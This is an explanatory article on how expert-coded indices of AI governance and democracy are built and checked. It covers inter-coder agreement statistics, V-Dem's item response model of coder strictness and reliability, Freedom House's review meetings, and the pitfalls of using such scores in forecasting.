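# Expert-coded indicators of AI governance: reliability, gaming and use in forecasting

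## What expert-coded indicators are, and what makes one reliable

AI governance is the laws, policies, institutions and working practices through which governments, companies and other organisations try to secure the benefits of AI and limit its harms. Several organisations publish indices that score countries on AI governance or something close to it, and a few grade AI companies. Many of these scores depend at some point on someone reading documents and choosing a number. Political scientists have scored democracy in much the same way for decades, and have argued for almost as long about whether to trust the results. If a new edition of an index shows that a country's AI governance improved, how much should readers believe it?

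The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, illustrates the problem. Governance is one of its six components. In December 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) that the country had climbed 14 places to 40th in the world. A day later, Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that the Philippines ranked 49th. A ministry statement in Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* compared Egypt's score of 57.5 points with its 55.6 the year before.

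Oxford Insights then withdrew the December figures. In the corrected January version, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the earlier scores and rankings were wrong, and they rank Ukraine 41st, the Philippines 43rd and Egypt 52nd. These ranks are still hard to compare with those for 2024 because the two editions measure different things. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition used 40 indicators to assess how ready governments were to implement AI in public services. The 2025 edition uses 69 indicators to assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. One place of Ukraine's original 14-place rise came from the error. The rest may reflect changes in Ukraine as well as the new question and indicators, and the two ranks alone don't show how much each contributed.

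Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, a rival index covering 135 countries. They also changed their method between editions, and they decline to compare overall scores across the two. They compare only matching items, such as whether a country had any policy framework on a given topic.

### Observable, expert-coded and self-reported indicators

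An observable indicator records a fact that anyone could check. A typical one, from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), is the number of AI-related laws that each G20 country passed between 2016 and 2025, which is 25 for the United States and 17 for South Korea. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the compilers search legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", analyse the texts with AI and check the results by hand, and they count a law once however many AI provisions it contains. Choosing these rules takes some judgement, but they are the same for every country, and a sceptic can reapply them to a disputed law.

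An expert-coded indicator depends on a coder's judgement about each case. For the Global Index on Responsible AI, researchers, most of them working on their own country, look for laws, strategies and programmes and fill in a questionnaire, which several layers of reviewers then check. Some answers are nearly factual, such as whether a document is a law or a guideline. Others require more judgement, such as whether a framework covers a theme "yes", "partially" or "no" (scored 1, 0.5 or 0), because sensible coders can disagree about what counts as "partially".

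With a self-reported indicator, the rated party supplies the answers. The AI maturity score in OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) comes from governments' replies to an OECD survey about their strategies, oversight bodies and uses of AI. Germany and the United States did not take part, so they have no 2025 score. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, a list covering 68 countries, also gets its information from the parliaments themselves. Rated parties may flatter themselves, but they can also leave themselves out, which is probably just as important a problem.

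These labels fit single indicators better than whole indices. Adeleke and colleagues combine 38 indicators, 23 from their own questionnaire and 15 from outside datasets. Two of the outside indicators come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large academic project that itself relies on coders. *The Methodology of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem)* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes V-Dem's factual indicators, which staff and country coordinators fill in, from its evaluative ones about how things work in practice, for which V-Dem seeks at least five experts per country and year.

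### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same case gets the same score from a second coder, or from the same coder on another day. Inter-coder reliability is how much coders working separately agree, beyond what chance would produce. A score is valid if it measures the thing it is named after.

A little algebra shows why the first does not bring the second. Suppose that each coder's score is the true value, plus an error $b$ that all the coders share, plus a random error of their own with standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtract one coder's score from another's and $b$ disappears. Any statistic built from the differences between coders is therefore blind to it. Averaging over $n$ coders does not help either, because the expected squared error of the average is

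$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

On a 100-point scale with $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 5$, one coder is typically off by about 11 points and the average of five coders by about 7. Adding more coders can't bring the typical error below 5.

If the shared error is the same in both editions, it cancels out of the change in a country's score, which helps readers who care more about trends than levels. Random errors do not cancel, and with five coders in each edition and errors independent between editions, they alone give the change a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a two-point rise would mean very little. If coders as a group become gloomier or more generous between editions, the shared error also changes, and the result looks exactly like a real change in the country.

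*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026), a small study of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, scored 353 sentences of the guidance for four kinds of gap. Its three "coders" were sets of automatic rules with strict, moderate and loose thresholds. Their agreement ranged from 0.93 to 1.0, where 1 is perfect, which human coders would rarely achieve. But the three sets of rules were variants of one procedure, so we would expect them to agree closely whether or not the procedure finds real gaps.

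The trouble with national scores is usually that their names suggest more than they measure. Adeleke and colleagues say that they rate whether governance measures exist and what they contain, and that they do not directly assess whether the measures work. The companion report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active. Even if two coders agreed perfectly on which frameworks exist, a reader who took the result to mean that people are protected from AI harms would be wrong about many countries.

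Reliability also depends on what evidence coders can see. The AGILE Index, from a consortium of Chinese research institutions, rates national AI governance on 43 indicators, and the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* notes that countries with publicly available governance data score markedly higher on it. The Forum concludes that transparency drives progress, which may be right, but the pattern would also appear if coders simply gave credit for what they could find. Adeleke and colleagues concede that differences in available evidence may influence their own results, and Iida and colleagues think that China, 8th in their ranking, probably belongs higher, in part because its government initiatives are hard to observe from outside. Coders who all rely on the same thin public record can agree with each other and still be wrong.

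### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders judge separately whether each of 100 countries has a binding AI law. The results look like this:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They give the same answer for 90 countries, so raw percent agreement is 90%, which sounds excellent. But most countries have no such law, and two people who said "no" nine times in ten without opening a single document would also agree most of the time. Both would say "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "yes" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the coders filled, where $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is chance agreement:

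$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The low figure is consistent with how often the coders disagreed about which countries had a law. At least one coder found a law in 15 countries, but both found one in only 5 of them.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If half the countries had binding laws and the coders still split on 10, five each way, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80, with as many disagreements as before. This makes it hard to compare kappas between indicators where "yes" is more common in one than the other, and a fixed pass mark for all indicators makes little sense.

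Kappa's other oddity, which matters more for what follows, is that it barely changes when all the disagreements run in one direction. Suppose coder A finds a law in 15 countries and coder B in only 5 of those 15, so that all 10 splits go the same way. Kappa is now 0.46, practically unchanged, but coder A has a looser idea of what counts. This is a threshold difference, and one could in principle correct for it. Two careful coders could differ this way over AI laws. The European Union's AI Act binds all 27 member states, and Adeleke and colleagues accept it in some cases as equivalent to a national framework. A coder who wants a statute from the national parliament would count Italy, which passed its own AI law in September 2025, but not most of its neighbours.

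Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction for chance to any number of coders and allows for missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it counts a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4.

An index can produce such figures with little extra work by having two people code a sample of cases. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sets out an AI Pluralism Index, commits to doing this for each release and reporting the result. Indexes more commonly report how much a country's rank changes when the index is recalculated with other weights and other ways of scaling the indicators, which can be mistaken for a check on the coding. Adeleke and colleagues, for example, rank South Africa 77th, with an interval from 48 to 79. The interval is useful because it shows how heavily the rank depends on those choices, but every recalculation uses the same coders' answers, so it doesn't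 show whether a second coder would have answered differently.

### Three ways to use a score in forecasting

Forecasters can use a score as a predictor, for example when they ask whether countries with high governance scores today are likelier to pass a binding AI law within two years. The score doesn't have to measure governance accurately for this, as long as it helps predict what happens next. Random error in the scores weakens their correlation with later outcomes, and a test can create a false correlation by using scores before they were available. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers evidence up to 30 September 2025, but its results were published the following summer, so a test that lets a forecaster use those scores from October 2025 gives them information nobody had at the time.

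Forecasters may also try to predict the score itself, such as Kenya's in the next edition. They then have to predict Kenya's policy, how the coders will judge it, and any change of method. If the publisher rewrites the questionnaire, a perfect forecast of Kenyan policy may still get the score wrong.

Finally, a publication can serve as the resolution source, which is used to decide whether a forecasting question resolves "yes" or "no". The indicator's validity affects how well the answer reflects a country's AI policy, but not how the question resolves, because whatever the publisher prints is the answer. The practical concerns are whether the edition appears on time and what happens if the publisher corrects it. A question on whether the Philippines would rank in the top 45 of the 2025 readiness index would have resolved "no" on the December report, which ranked it 49th, and "yes" on the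 January report, which ranked it 43rd.

### What people propose to do about it

Researchers and publishers differ on how to make coders' judgement trustworthy, or whether to try. V-Dem collects several separate ratings, uses a statistical model to estimate each coder's thresholds and reliability, and publishes a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. At Freedom House, the American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, analysts and advisers discuss proposed scores until they settle on one. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng would rely more on countable facts, such as whether incumbents lose elections, because they doubt that coders' errors are independent of one another. Other scholars treat scores mainly as a way to put pressure on the people they rate, by embarrassing or rewarding them, and so study what a government does once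 it knows that someone is scoring it. V-Dem's organisers keep their coders' names secret, partly because some countries have an incentive to influence the ratings.

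## V-Dem: modelling disagreement between coders

V-Dem's coders rate, among other things, how free a country's people are from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to get rid of political opponents. A rating of 0 means that such killings are systematic and that top leaders typically incite and approve them. At 1 they are frequent and top leaders are not actively trying to prevent them, at 2 they happen occasionally, at 3 there are a few isolated cases, and at 4 there are none. Nobody can look up the right answer, because many governments that kill their opponents try to hide it.

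Suppose five coders rate the same country in the same year and answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Most projects of this kind would publish the average, 3. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, object that an average treats all five coders as equally reliable and assumes they all read the scale the same way. The coder who answered 2 may be strict and have rated every year a step below the others, in which case the 2 is as informative as another coder's 3. Or the coder may be careless, and then the 2 carries little information. One year of ratings can't show which, but a century of ratings often can, and many V-Dem coders rate a country for every year since 1900.

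V-Dem keeps the disagreement between coders and models it. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, suggest that "the noise in the data is as informative as the signal". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, the latest version of a working paper that V-Dem updates every year.

### The coders

For the 2026 edition, V-Dem recruited an average of 5.1 coders per country and topic, just above its target of five. More than 5,000 people have taken part since the project began. Three quarters of them have a doctorate, and about 70% work at a university. Coppedge and colleagues look for knowledge of the topic, a connection to the country, seriousness, impartiality, and a mix of professions among each country's coders. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, though V-Dem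 makes exceptions where it can't find enough qualified people or where the work would endanger them. V-Dem excludes candidates with close ties to a political party or to senior officials, past or present.

Each coder works alone and reports, on a 100-point scale, how confident they are in each rating. The method depends on this independence because it uses the pattern of disagreement between coders. That pattern would be lost if coders discussed their ratings first and settled on a common answer, as Freedom House's analysts and advisers do.

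### From the truth to a rating

Take one country in one year, and call the true degree of freedom from political killings $z$. This is a latent trait on a continuous scale, where 0 is roughly the average of all countries and years and 1 is roughly one standard deviation better. Coder $r$ perceives the truth with some error:

$$\tilde y_r = z + e_r, \qquad e_r \sim N(0, \sigma_r^2)$$

The errors average zero, and their typical size, $\sigma_r$, is smaller for more careful coders.

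Coder $r$ then turns this perception into a whole number from 0 to 4 using four personal thresholds, $\tau_{r,1} < \tau_{r,2} < \tau_{r,3} < \tau_{r,4}$. A perception below the first threshold becomes a 0, one between the first and the second becomes a 1, and so on, until anything above the fourth becomes a 4. A strict coder has high thresholds and so demands more before giving a good rating. Technical papers call differences in thresholds between coders "differential item functioning".

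These two assumptions give the probability of each rating. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, and set $\tau_{r,0} = -\infty$ and $\tau_{r,5} = \infty$ so that the formula also works at the ends of the scale. Then

$$\Pr(y_r = k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k+1} - z}{\sigma_r}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k} - z}{\sigma_r}\right).$$

With $\beta_r = 1/\sigma_r$ and $\gamma_{r,k} = \tau_{r,k}/\sigma_r$, the same expression becomes

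$$\Pr(y_r = k) = \Phi(\gamma_{r,k+1} - \beta_r z) - \Phi(\gamma_{r,k} - \beta_r z).$$

This second form is an item response theory model, a type of model psychologists developed for educational tests. The reliability parameter $\beta_r$ measures how closely a coder's ratings track the true value. If it is near zero, the ratings are almost pure noise.

Some numbers help here. For their simulations, Marquardt and Pemstein derived typical thresholds for this question from V-Dem's real ratings, at −0.88, −0.31, 0.14 and 0.83. Let the true value be 0.5, which a coder with those thresholds and no error would rate 3. Three imaginary coders would then give each rating with these probabilities, in per cent (rounded):

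| Coder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, typical thresholds ($\beta = 2$) | 0 | 5 | 18 | 51 | 25 |
| Careful but strict, thresholds 0.5 higher ($\beta = 2$) | 4 | 23 | 34 | 34 | 5 |
| Careless, typical thresholds ($\beta = 0.5$) | 25 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 43 |

The strict coder's ratings would average about 2.1 and the careless coder's about 2.4, so the strict coder's average is the furthest of the three from the correct rating of 3. But these ratings are far more useful than the careless coder's, because the error is nearly the same every time and anyone who knows the strict coder's thresholds can correct for it.

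The model distinguishes strict coders from careless ones by comparing their ratings over many cases. When a country improves or deteriorates, a strict coder's ratings move with everyone else's but sit lower on the scale. A careless coder's ratings move at the wrong times or for no reason. This only works if several coders rate the same cases and each of them rates many, so an index that assigns one researcher to each country can't estimate either strictness or carelessness.

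### How much weight each coder gets

Suppose for a moment that we knew every coder's thresholds, reliability and exact perception. Before any ratings come in, the model treats $z$ as normally distributed around some starting value $m$, with variance 1. Multiplying this by the probability of each perception gives, up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior (the distribution of $z$ after taking the ratings into account):

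$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(z - m)^2 + \sum_r \beta_r^2\,(\tilde y_r - z)^2\Big]$$

The square appears because the variance of a coder's error is $\sigma_r^2 = 1/\beta_r^2$. Collecting the terms in $z$ shows that the posterior is also normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{m + \sum_r \beta_r^2\,\tilde y_r}{1 + \sum_r \beta_r^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_r \beta_r^2}.$$

A coder's weight is therefore $\beta_r^2$. Pemstein and colleagues print plain $\beta_r$ in the corresponding formulas, which doesn't follow from their definition of $\beta_r$ as $1/\sigma_r$. This looks like a slip in the write-up. It shouldn't affect V-Dem's scores, because their published computer code works directly from the rating probabilities above and never uses the weight formula.

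Suppose five coders have $\beta$ of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The squares of these values sum to 7.25 and the prior adds 1, for a total weight of 8.25. The posterior standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{8.25} \approx 0.35$. The best coder has 48% of the total weight and the worst has 3%. The printed formula, which does not square $\beta$, would give them 31% and 8%. With a single coder whose $\beta$ is 1, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Adjacent thresholds for this question are typically 0.45 to 0.69 apart, so this standard deviation is wider than any of the three middle categories.

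The real uncertainty is larger than in this example. A rating of 3 shows only that the coder's perception fell between two thresholds, and the model has to estimate the thresholds and the reliabilities from the same ratings. V-Dem does this by simulation, keeping 1,800 draws of every unknown quantity, and publishes the median draw as the score.

V-Dem publishes each score with an interval that contains 68% of the posterior probability. As a rule of thumb, Pemstein and colleagues suggest that if the intervals for two years don't overlap, readers can be fairly confident that something changed. For two independent estimates with a standard deviation of 0.35 each, the intervals separate once the scores differ by about 0.7, and at that point the probability that the change is in the stated direction is about 92%. The two estimates are not independent, since mostly the same people rated both years,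 so it is better to count how often the later year comes out higher in the 1,800 draws.

### The starting assumptions

V-Dem's Bayesian model needs a prior for each unknown, an assumption about which values are plausible before the ratings come in. Because V-Dem has only five coders per country, its priors matter more than they would in a model of exam results from thousands of pupils.

The prior for $\beta_r$ is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, cut off at zero. The cut-off assumes that no coder reads the scale backwards. That seems a mild assumption, although Marquardt and Pemstein mention occasionally seeing coders who raise their ratings when everyone else lowers theirs. Such a coder ends up with a $\beta$ close to zero, so their ratings have little effect on the estimates.

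The model assumes that each coder's thresholds lie near the average for coders of the same country, and that country averages lie near a world average. The spread parameter is 0.2 at both levels, which is small on a scale where countries typically differ by about 1. Pemstein and colleagues call this value somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it after much experimentation. The clustering is useful for coders who never use part of the scale. Someone who has only rated Switzerland has probably never given a 0, so their ratings can't show where they would draw the line between 0 and 1, and the model estimates that threshold from those of similar coders.

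V-Dem had to improvise most on the prior for $z$. Statisticians would normally set the starting value $m$ to 0 for every country. When V-Dem tried this, countries with near-perfect ratings and few links to other countries drifted towards the middle. The Netherlands came out worse in 2013 and 2014 than before, although those were the only years in which all its coders agreed that it had no political killings. V-Dem now sets $m$ to the average of the country's raw ratings, weighted by the coders' stated confidence and rescaled to the latent scale. The model starts from this average and moves away from it where the data show that coders differ in strictness or care.

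This solves the Dutch problem, but the same ratings now enter the model twice, once through $m$ and once through the coders' perceptions. In the weight formula, the starting value acts like an extra coder with $\beta = 1$ who has copied the others. With five good coders, the starting value makes little difference (the standard deviation would be 0.37 without it). With a single coder, it cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.71, so the intervals for countries and periods with few coders are probably somewhat too narrow.

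### Linking one country's scale to another's

Coders of the same country overlap on a century or more of ratings, which is plenty for comparing their strictness. There is far less evidence for comparing coders of different countries. If every coder of Norway were strict and every coder of Portugal lenient, Norway would score too low relative to Portugal, and the two separate sets of ratings would not show it. *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys* (Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang, 2015) identified this early on as a central difficulty for V-Dem.

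The most direct remedy is to use bridge coders, who each rate a second country over the same long period as their first. Coppedge and colleagues report about 600 of them in one passage and about 700 in another, or 12 to 14% of everyone who has ever coded for V-Dem. V-Dem at first encouraged bridge coders to choose a country with a very different history, to see how they used the whole scale, but now asks them to take countries that have few bridge coders.

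About 350 lateral coders rated an average of 5.5 other countries each at a single date, usually January 2012. When V-Dem combined their ratings with those of coders who had followed a country for a century, the country's score could jump in that year even if nothing there had changed, because the lateral coders might see the country differently. Since version 10, in 2020, V-Dem has used lateral ratings only to estimate coders' thresholds and reliability, and they no longer feed directly into the country's own score.

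Few people can rate a second country well, so V-Dem uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries that any coder can rate. Each vignette omits names and dates but contains everything a coder needs to choose a rating. One for this question might describe a state whose police killed two opposition organisers and whose government then prosecuted the officers. If coders of Norway tend to rate it 2 and coders of Portugal 3, the difference helps the model estimate both groups' thresholds. V-Dem tries to write each vignette so that it falls close to the line between two ratings, where coders' answers give the most information about their thresholds.

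V-Dem began with 116 vignettes for 31 questions in 2015–16 and now has them for essentially every question that coders answer. They are optional, and each participant gets a random selection, but close to 80% of returning coders have often taken part. When coders can't agree on which of two invented countries is worse, the vignettes provide little information about the coders' thresholds, so V-Dem rewrites them. In 2018 it replaced about a fifth of its vignettes, those that had performed worst.

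Marquardt and Pemstein counted the links that shared coders created between countries for the political killings question in the 2016 data, before V-Dem had vignettes for most questions. The typical country shared at least one coder with 22 others, but 4% of countries shared none. Of the individual observations, 18% had no coder who had also rated another country, and a further 27% were linked to only one other country. The links have since improved, and Pemstein and colleagues now find only one to three completely isolated countries per question. However, they say they lack the data to model threshold differences fully across countries, and can't rule out that some scores are not comparable. Where there are few links, the model relies on its starting assumption that coders everywhere read the scale alike. A rise or fall within one country is therefore generally more reliable than a small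 gap between two countries.

### Stable years and new coders

Many northern European countries have had perfect ratings from every coder for decades. Coders don't reassess the Danish police, for example, for each of sixty years. V-Dem's website even lets them apply one rating to a long period by clicking and dragging, so any mistake in that judgement repeats in every year. If the model counted each year separately, it would treat the same ratings from five coders over sixty years as sixty separate agreements and estimate that the coders were extremely reliable.

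V-Dem therefore treats any stretch of time in which no coder changes their rating as one observation. Sixty years of unanimous 4s count only once, so estimates of the coders' reliability are much less certain. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably too cautious, since coders may well have reconsidered their ratings every decade or so, but they prefer to err in this direction. As a side effect, a coder who rated only a few years of a long stable stretch counts as having rated all of it.

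A more common approach assumes that each year's value is close to the previous year's. V-Dem tried this and gave it up. Every coder had put Germany in the lowest category during the Holocaust, but the country's good post-war ratings pulled the estimates for that period well above that category. In countries with low ratings and few coders, a bad year could lower the estimates for earlier years, contradicting the coders' ratings.

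Turnover among coders creates a different problem. The original coders rated every year from 1900 to 2012. Many then dropped out, and for several years their replacements rated only the period from 2005 onwards. Someone who has just rated 1942 may have a different idea of "frequent" killings from someone who has only thought about the past two decades. A country's score can therefore change when a coder is replaced, even though nothing in the country has changed.

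For replacements recruited before version 10, V-Dem calculates the average gap between the new coders' ratings and those of the country's full-period coders in the years both groups rated. If the new coders average 2.8 and the full-period coders average 3.3, V-Dem adds 0.5 to the new coders' ratings, up to the top of the scale, when it computes the starting value $m$. The correction changes only $m$, so the thresholds have to account for any remaining difference. Since version 10, V-Dem has also asked new coders to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they consider the whole century. Their ratings in the shared years are closer to the full-period coders' than those of earlier recruits were.

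V-Dem also covers 91 countries from 1789 to 1900, typically with one coder per country. These historians tend to rate more generously than coders of the modern period, probably because most countries were much less democratic in the nineteenth century. They also rate about twenty later years that other coders have covered, usually 1900 to 1920, and V-Dem uses the difference to correct the historians' ratings in the same way.

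### Checks on divergent coders

Since version 13, in 2023, V-Dem has used the model to look for suspicious ratings. It predicts each coder's ratings from the coder's estimated thresholds and reliability in the previous edition and from the other coders' ratings this year. A large difference between the predicted and actual ratings prompts a closer look. V-Dem's staff also search for coders who give the same answer throughout while others see changes, for repeating sequences of numbers, and for sudden shifts across many questions. They look for two kinds of shift, one across past years and one in the latest years, and for each they typically examine fewer than 1% of the 1,200 to 1,700 coders active in a given year.

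When a coder's ratings look divergent, Coppedge and colleagues start from a strong presumption that the coder is right, and check whether an event such as a coup or rapid regime change might explain the divergence. If nothing does, they reassess the coder against the recruitment criteria. In over ten years they have removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen people, and they archive the originals. This restraint makes sense because the check measures how far a coder departs from the group and from their own past pattern, so a coder who notices a crackdown before the others will also look divergent.

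### Does the model beat a plain average?

In 2018 Marquardt and Pemstein compared six versions of the model with the plain average. Only some versions let coders differ in reliability. Some ignored differences in strictness, some let each coder be stricter or more lenient by a constant amount, and some gave each coder their own set of thresholds. They also tested Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, an older method that corrects for how people stretch or shift a scale.

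On V-Dem's real ratings for political killings, the model scores correlated between 0.89 and 0.99 with the averages, so the choice of method makes little difference for broad comparisons. The ranking of countries and years changed more, with one rank correlation as low as 0.72. The models also gave much narrower uncertainty ranges than the averages, whose 95% intervals often covered most of the scale. These results don't show which method is more accurate, because the true values are unknown.

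Because the true values are unknown, the researchers tested the methods on simulated ratings. They treated the averages of the real ratings as the true values and kept the real pattern of which coders had rated which countries and years. They varied how much coders differed in reliability (not at all, moderately or a lot) and used seven patterns of differences in strictness, from none to extreme. They simulated each of the 21 combinations three times. In the worst case, about 18% of coders tended to move their ratings in the opposite direction to the true values. The researchers then measured the average squared distance between each method's estimates and the true values.

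When coders were equally reliable and read the scale alike, the models did about as well as the average of their scores. The models did better than the average as coders became more different, and when coders differed greatly, it was essential to let reliability vary. Giving each coder personal thresholds was the safest choice overall. The simpler version, with one constant shift per coder, did better only when some coders were uniformly and extremely strict or lenient, which Marquardt and Pemstein consider unlikely.

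They repeated the exercise with other patterns of links between countries. When every coder rated every year of each country they covered, all methods improved and the choice between them mattered less. When no coder rated more than one country, the models still beat the average, but they made large errors if coders differed a lot in strictness.

This is good evidence that modelling disagreement rarely does harm and sometimes helps a great deal, but it comes from the people who build V-Dem's model. The artificial coders also behaved much as that model assumes, each with a fixed level of reliability and with random, independent errors. A follow-up, *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021), tested how much the results depend on such assumptions about how coders produce ratings. Pemstein and colleagues report that the V-Dem model did as well as its rivals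 or better under a variety of assumptions.

### Which coders are reliable?

If the model gave some coders low weights for bad reasons, for example women because most coders are men, its scores would be biased and its uncertainty intervals would not show it. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019), in *What makes experts reliable?*, looked for such patterns. They randomly picked six of V-Dem's 121 questions with ordered answers, including one on women's freedom of discussion, where a difference between men and women seemed most likely. They then estimated each coder's $\beta$ and tested whether it correlated with the coder's background or way of working, controlling for country and year.

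Most characteristics, including gender, age and type of employer, made little difference to reliability. Coders who lived in the country they rated, which V-Dem's recruiters value, were not consistently more or less reliable than others. Confident coders had a higher $\beta$ on five of the six questions. Coders who had rated Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic were less reliable on four questions and slightly more reliable on the other two.

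Among coders who changed their ratings at all, those who varied them more were more reliable, and this was the only pattern that held for all six questions. Marquardt and colleagues plausibly take variation as a sign of attention, but the result is partly built into the measure, because a coder whose ratings barely change while everyone else's do will get a low $\beta$ almost by definition.

The earlier working-paper version, *What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018), reports that about half of the coders never filled in the questionnaire on their background, although those who skipped it were about as reliable as the rest. The country and year that a coder rated explained 16 to 19% of the variation in $\beta$ on their own, so some coders who look careless may have rated countries that are hard to code.

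The same working paper points out that reliability is not necessarily accuracy. $\beta$ is higher for coders who agree with the others, so when one coder sees something that most of them miss, the model gives the best-informed person the least weight.

### Errors that coders share

Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely assumes away systematic bias other than differences in thresholds. It assumes that each coder's errors average zero and are independent of other coders' errors. An error $b$ shared by all five coders therefore biases the model's estimate much as it would bias a plain average. It also shifts the starting value, which comes from the same ratings. The posterior standard deviation in the example above stays at 0.35 because $1 + \sum_r \beta_r^2$ does not depend on $b$.

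Vignettes and bridge coders can catch the part of this that comes from how a country's coders read the scale, but not a shared mistake about the facts, because a vignette supplies all the facts.

The model also cannot correct for coders who become stricter as a group over time, because it gives each coder one set of thresholds for all years. Little and Meng worry about this sort of error.

V-Dem has used its coders' answers to the background questionnaire to look for bias in their ratings. Coppedge and colleagues found that only one trait consistently predicts ratings. Coders rate their own country more harshly than foreigners do. This suggests that coders' other traits and opinions don't consistently bias their ratings, but the test can't detect an error that all coders make. Comparison with other indices has the same weakness. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy correlates at 0.90 with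 Freedom House's political rights ratings and at 0.85 with Polity, another long-running index of political regimes. But the people behind those ratings follow much the same news as V-Dem's coders, and a mistake common to all of them would raise these correlations.

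## Freedom House: settling disagreement by review

Freedom House, which has scored countries since the 1970s, relies on meetings to settle disagreements between coders. A coder who has seen something the others missed could show them the evidence in a meeting and change their minds, but might get little weight in V-Dem's model. The latest edition, *Freedom in the World 2026*, covers 195 countries and 13 territories during 2025.

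### How Bolivia became Free

Freedom House asks 25 questions about each country and awards 0 to 4 points for each. Ten questions concern political rights, for a maximum of 40 points, and fifteen concern civil liberties, for a maximum of 60. One question is whether the head of government won power in free and fair elections. The guidance tells coders, whom Freedom House calls analysts, to consider whether reputable monitors approved of the election, whether the ballot was secret and whether women could stand. Under an extra question, Freedom House deducts up to 4 points for ethnic cleansing or other forced demographic change, so the lowest possible total is −4.

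Bolivia gained 4 points in the 2026 edition and moved from Partly Free to Free. According to Freedom House, voters and state institutions resisted attempts by a former president's faction to interfere in the general elections, the opposition won, and power changed hands peacefully.

Under Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025), the analyst starts from the previous year's scores, and a score typically changes only if something happened during the year to justify it. Gradual change without a single big event is only occasionally enough. Bolivia's analyst therefore had to decide which questions the elections affected and by how much. The analyst also had to draft a report on the country from news, research, human rights reports and personal contacts.

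Then the analyst defends the proposed scores to Freedom House staff and outside advisers at a regional review meeting. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, reviewers compare the scores with those of other countries and earlier years. For example, Malawi also became Free after its incumbent president lost an election, but it gained only 3 points, so a reviewer could fairly ask why Bolivia deserved one more. The final scores represent a consensus of analysts, advisers and staff, but the staff are responsible for any final decision. The 2026 edition had 134 analysts and 28 advisers.

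In the last step, Freedom House converts the political rights and civil liberties scores to ratings from 1 to 7, and the average of the two ratings decides a country's status. It stopped highlighting the ratings with the 2020 edition, but the formula is the same. The two ratings count equally, although political rights has 40 points and civil liberties has 60, so a political rights point counts 1.5 times as much toward a country's status as a civil liberties point. Two countries with the same total out of 100 can therefore end up in different categories. Each rating covers a range of scores, so one point can change the status of a country at a boundary, while Sri Lanka gained 5 points in 2025 and stayed Partly Free.

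### The case for arguing it out

Suppose four coders give a country 3 for media freedom, and a fifth, who has read an unpublicised order closing several newspapers, gives it 1. The average is 2.6, and V-Dem's model might produce a score even closer to 3. People in a meeting can read the order and agree on 1, which a formula can't do because it uses only the scores.

Discussion can also deal with differences in the thresholds analysts use for each score. V-Dem needs vignettes, bridge coders and extensive statistics to work out when one coder's 2 is equivalent to another's 3. In a review meeting, someone can ask the analyst what a 2 means and why a neighbouring country got a 3 for similar conduct. Freedom House describes its approach as "holding up country against country and year against year".

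The written report may be the best argument for this method, because it gives readers reasons they can dispute. The United States fell 3 points to 81 in the 2026 edition. Freedom House blames paralysis in Congress, the executive's growing use of unilateral power, pressure on political speech, and weaker safeguards against corruption. A reader may doubt that the longest government shutdown in US history made Americans less free, but knows what the disagreement is about. V-Dem's intervals are useful in a different way, but they don't show which event the coders had in mind.

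Review also requires fewer coders. Freedom House has fewer analysts than cases, a small fraction of the number V-Dem's method requires. This probably helps explain why some AI governance indices, which have much smaller budgets than V-Dem, also settle scores by review.

Review depends on the person with the best evidence winning the argument, but the winner may instead be the most senior person or whoever argues longest. Because analysts start from last year's score, a score that was wrong in 2015 can also stay wrong until some event gives them a reason to revisit it.

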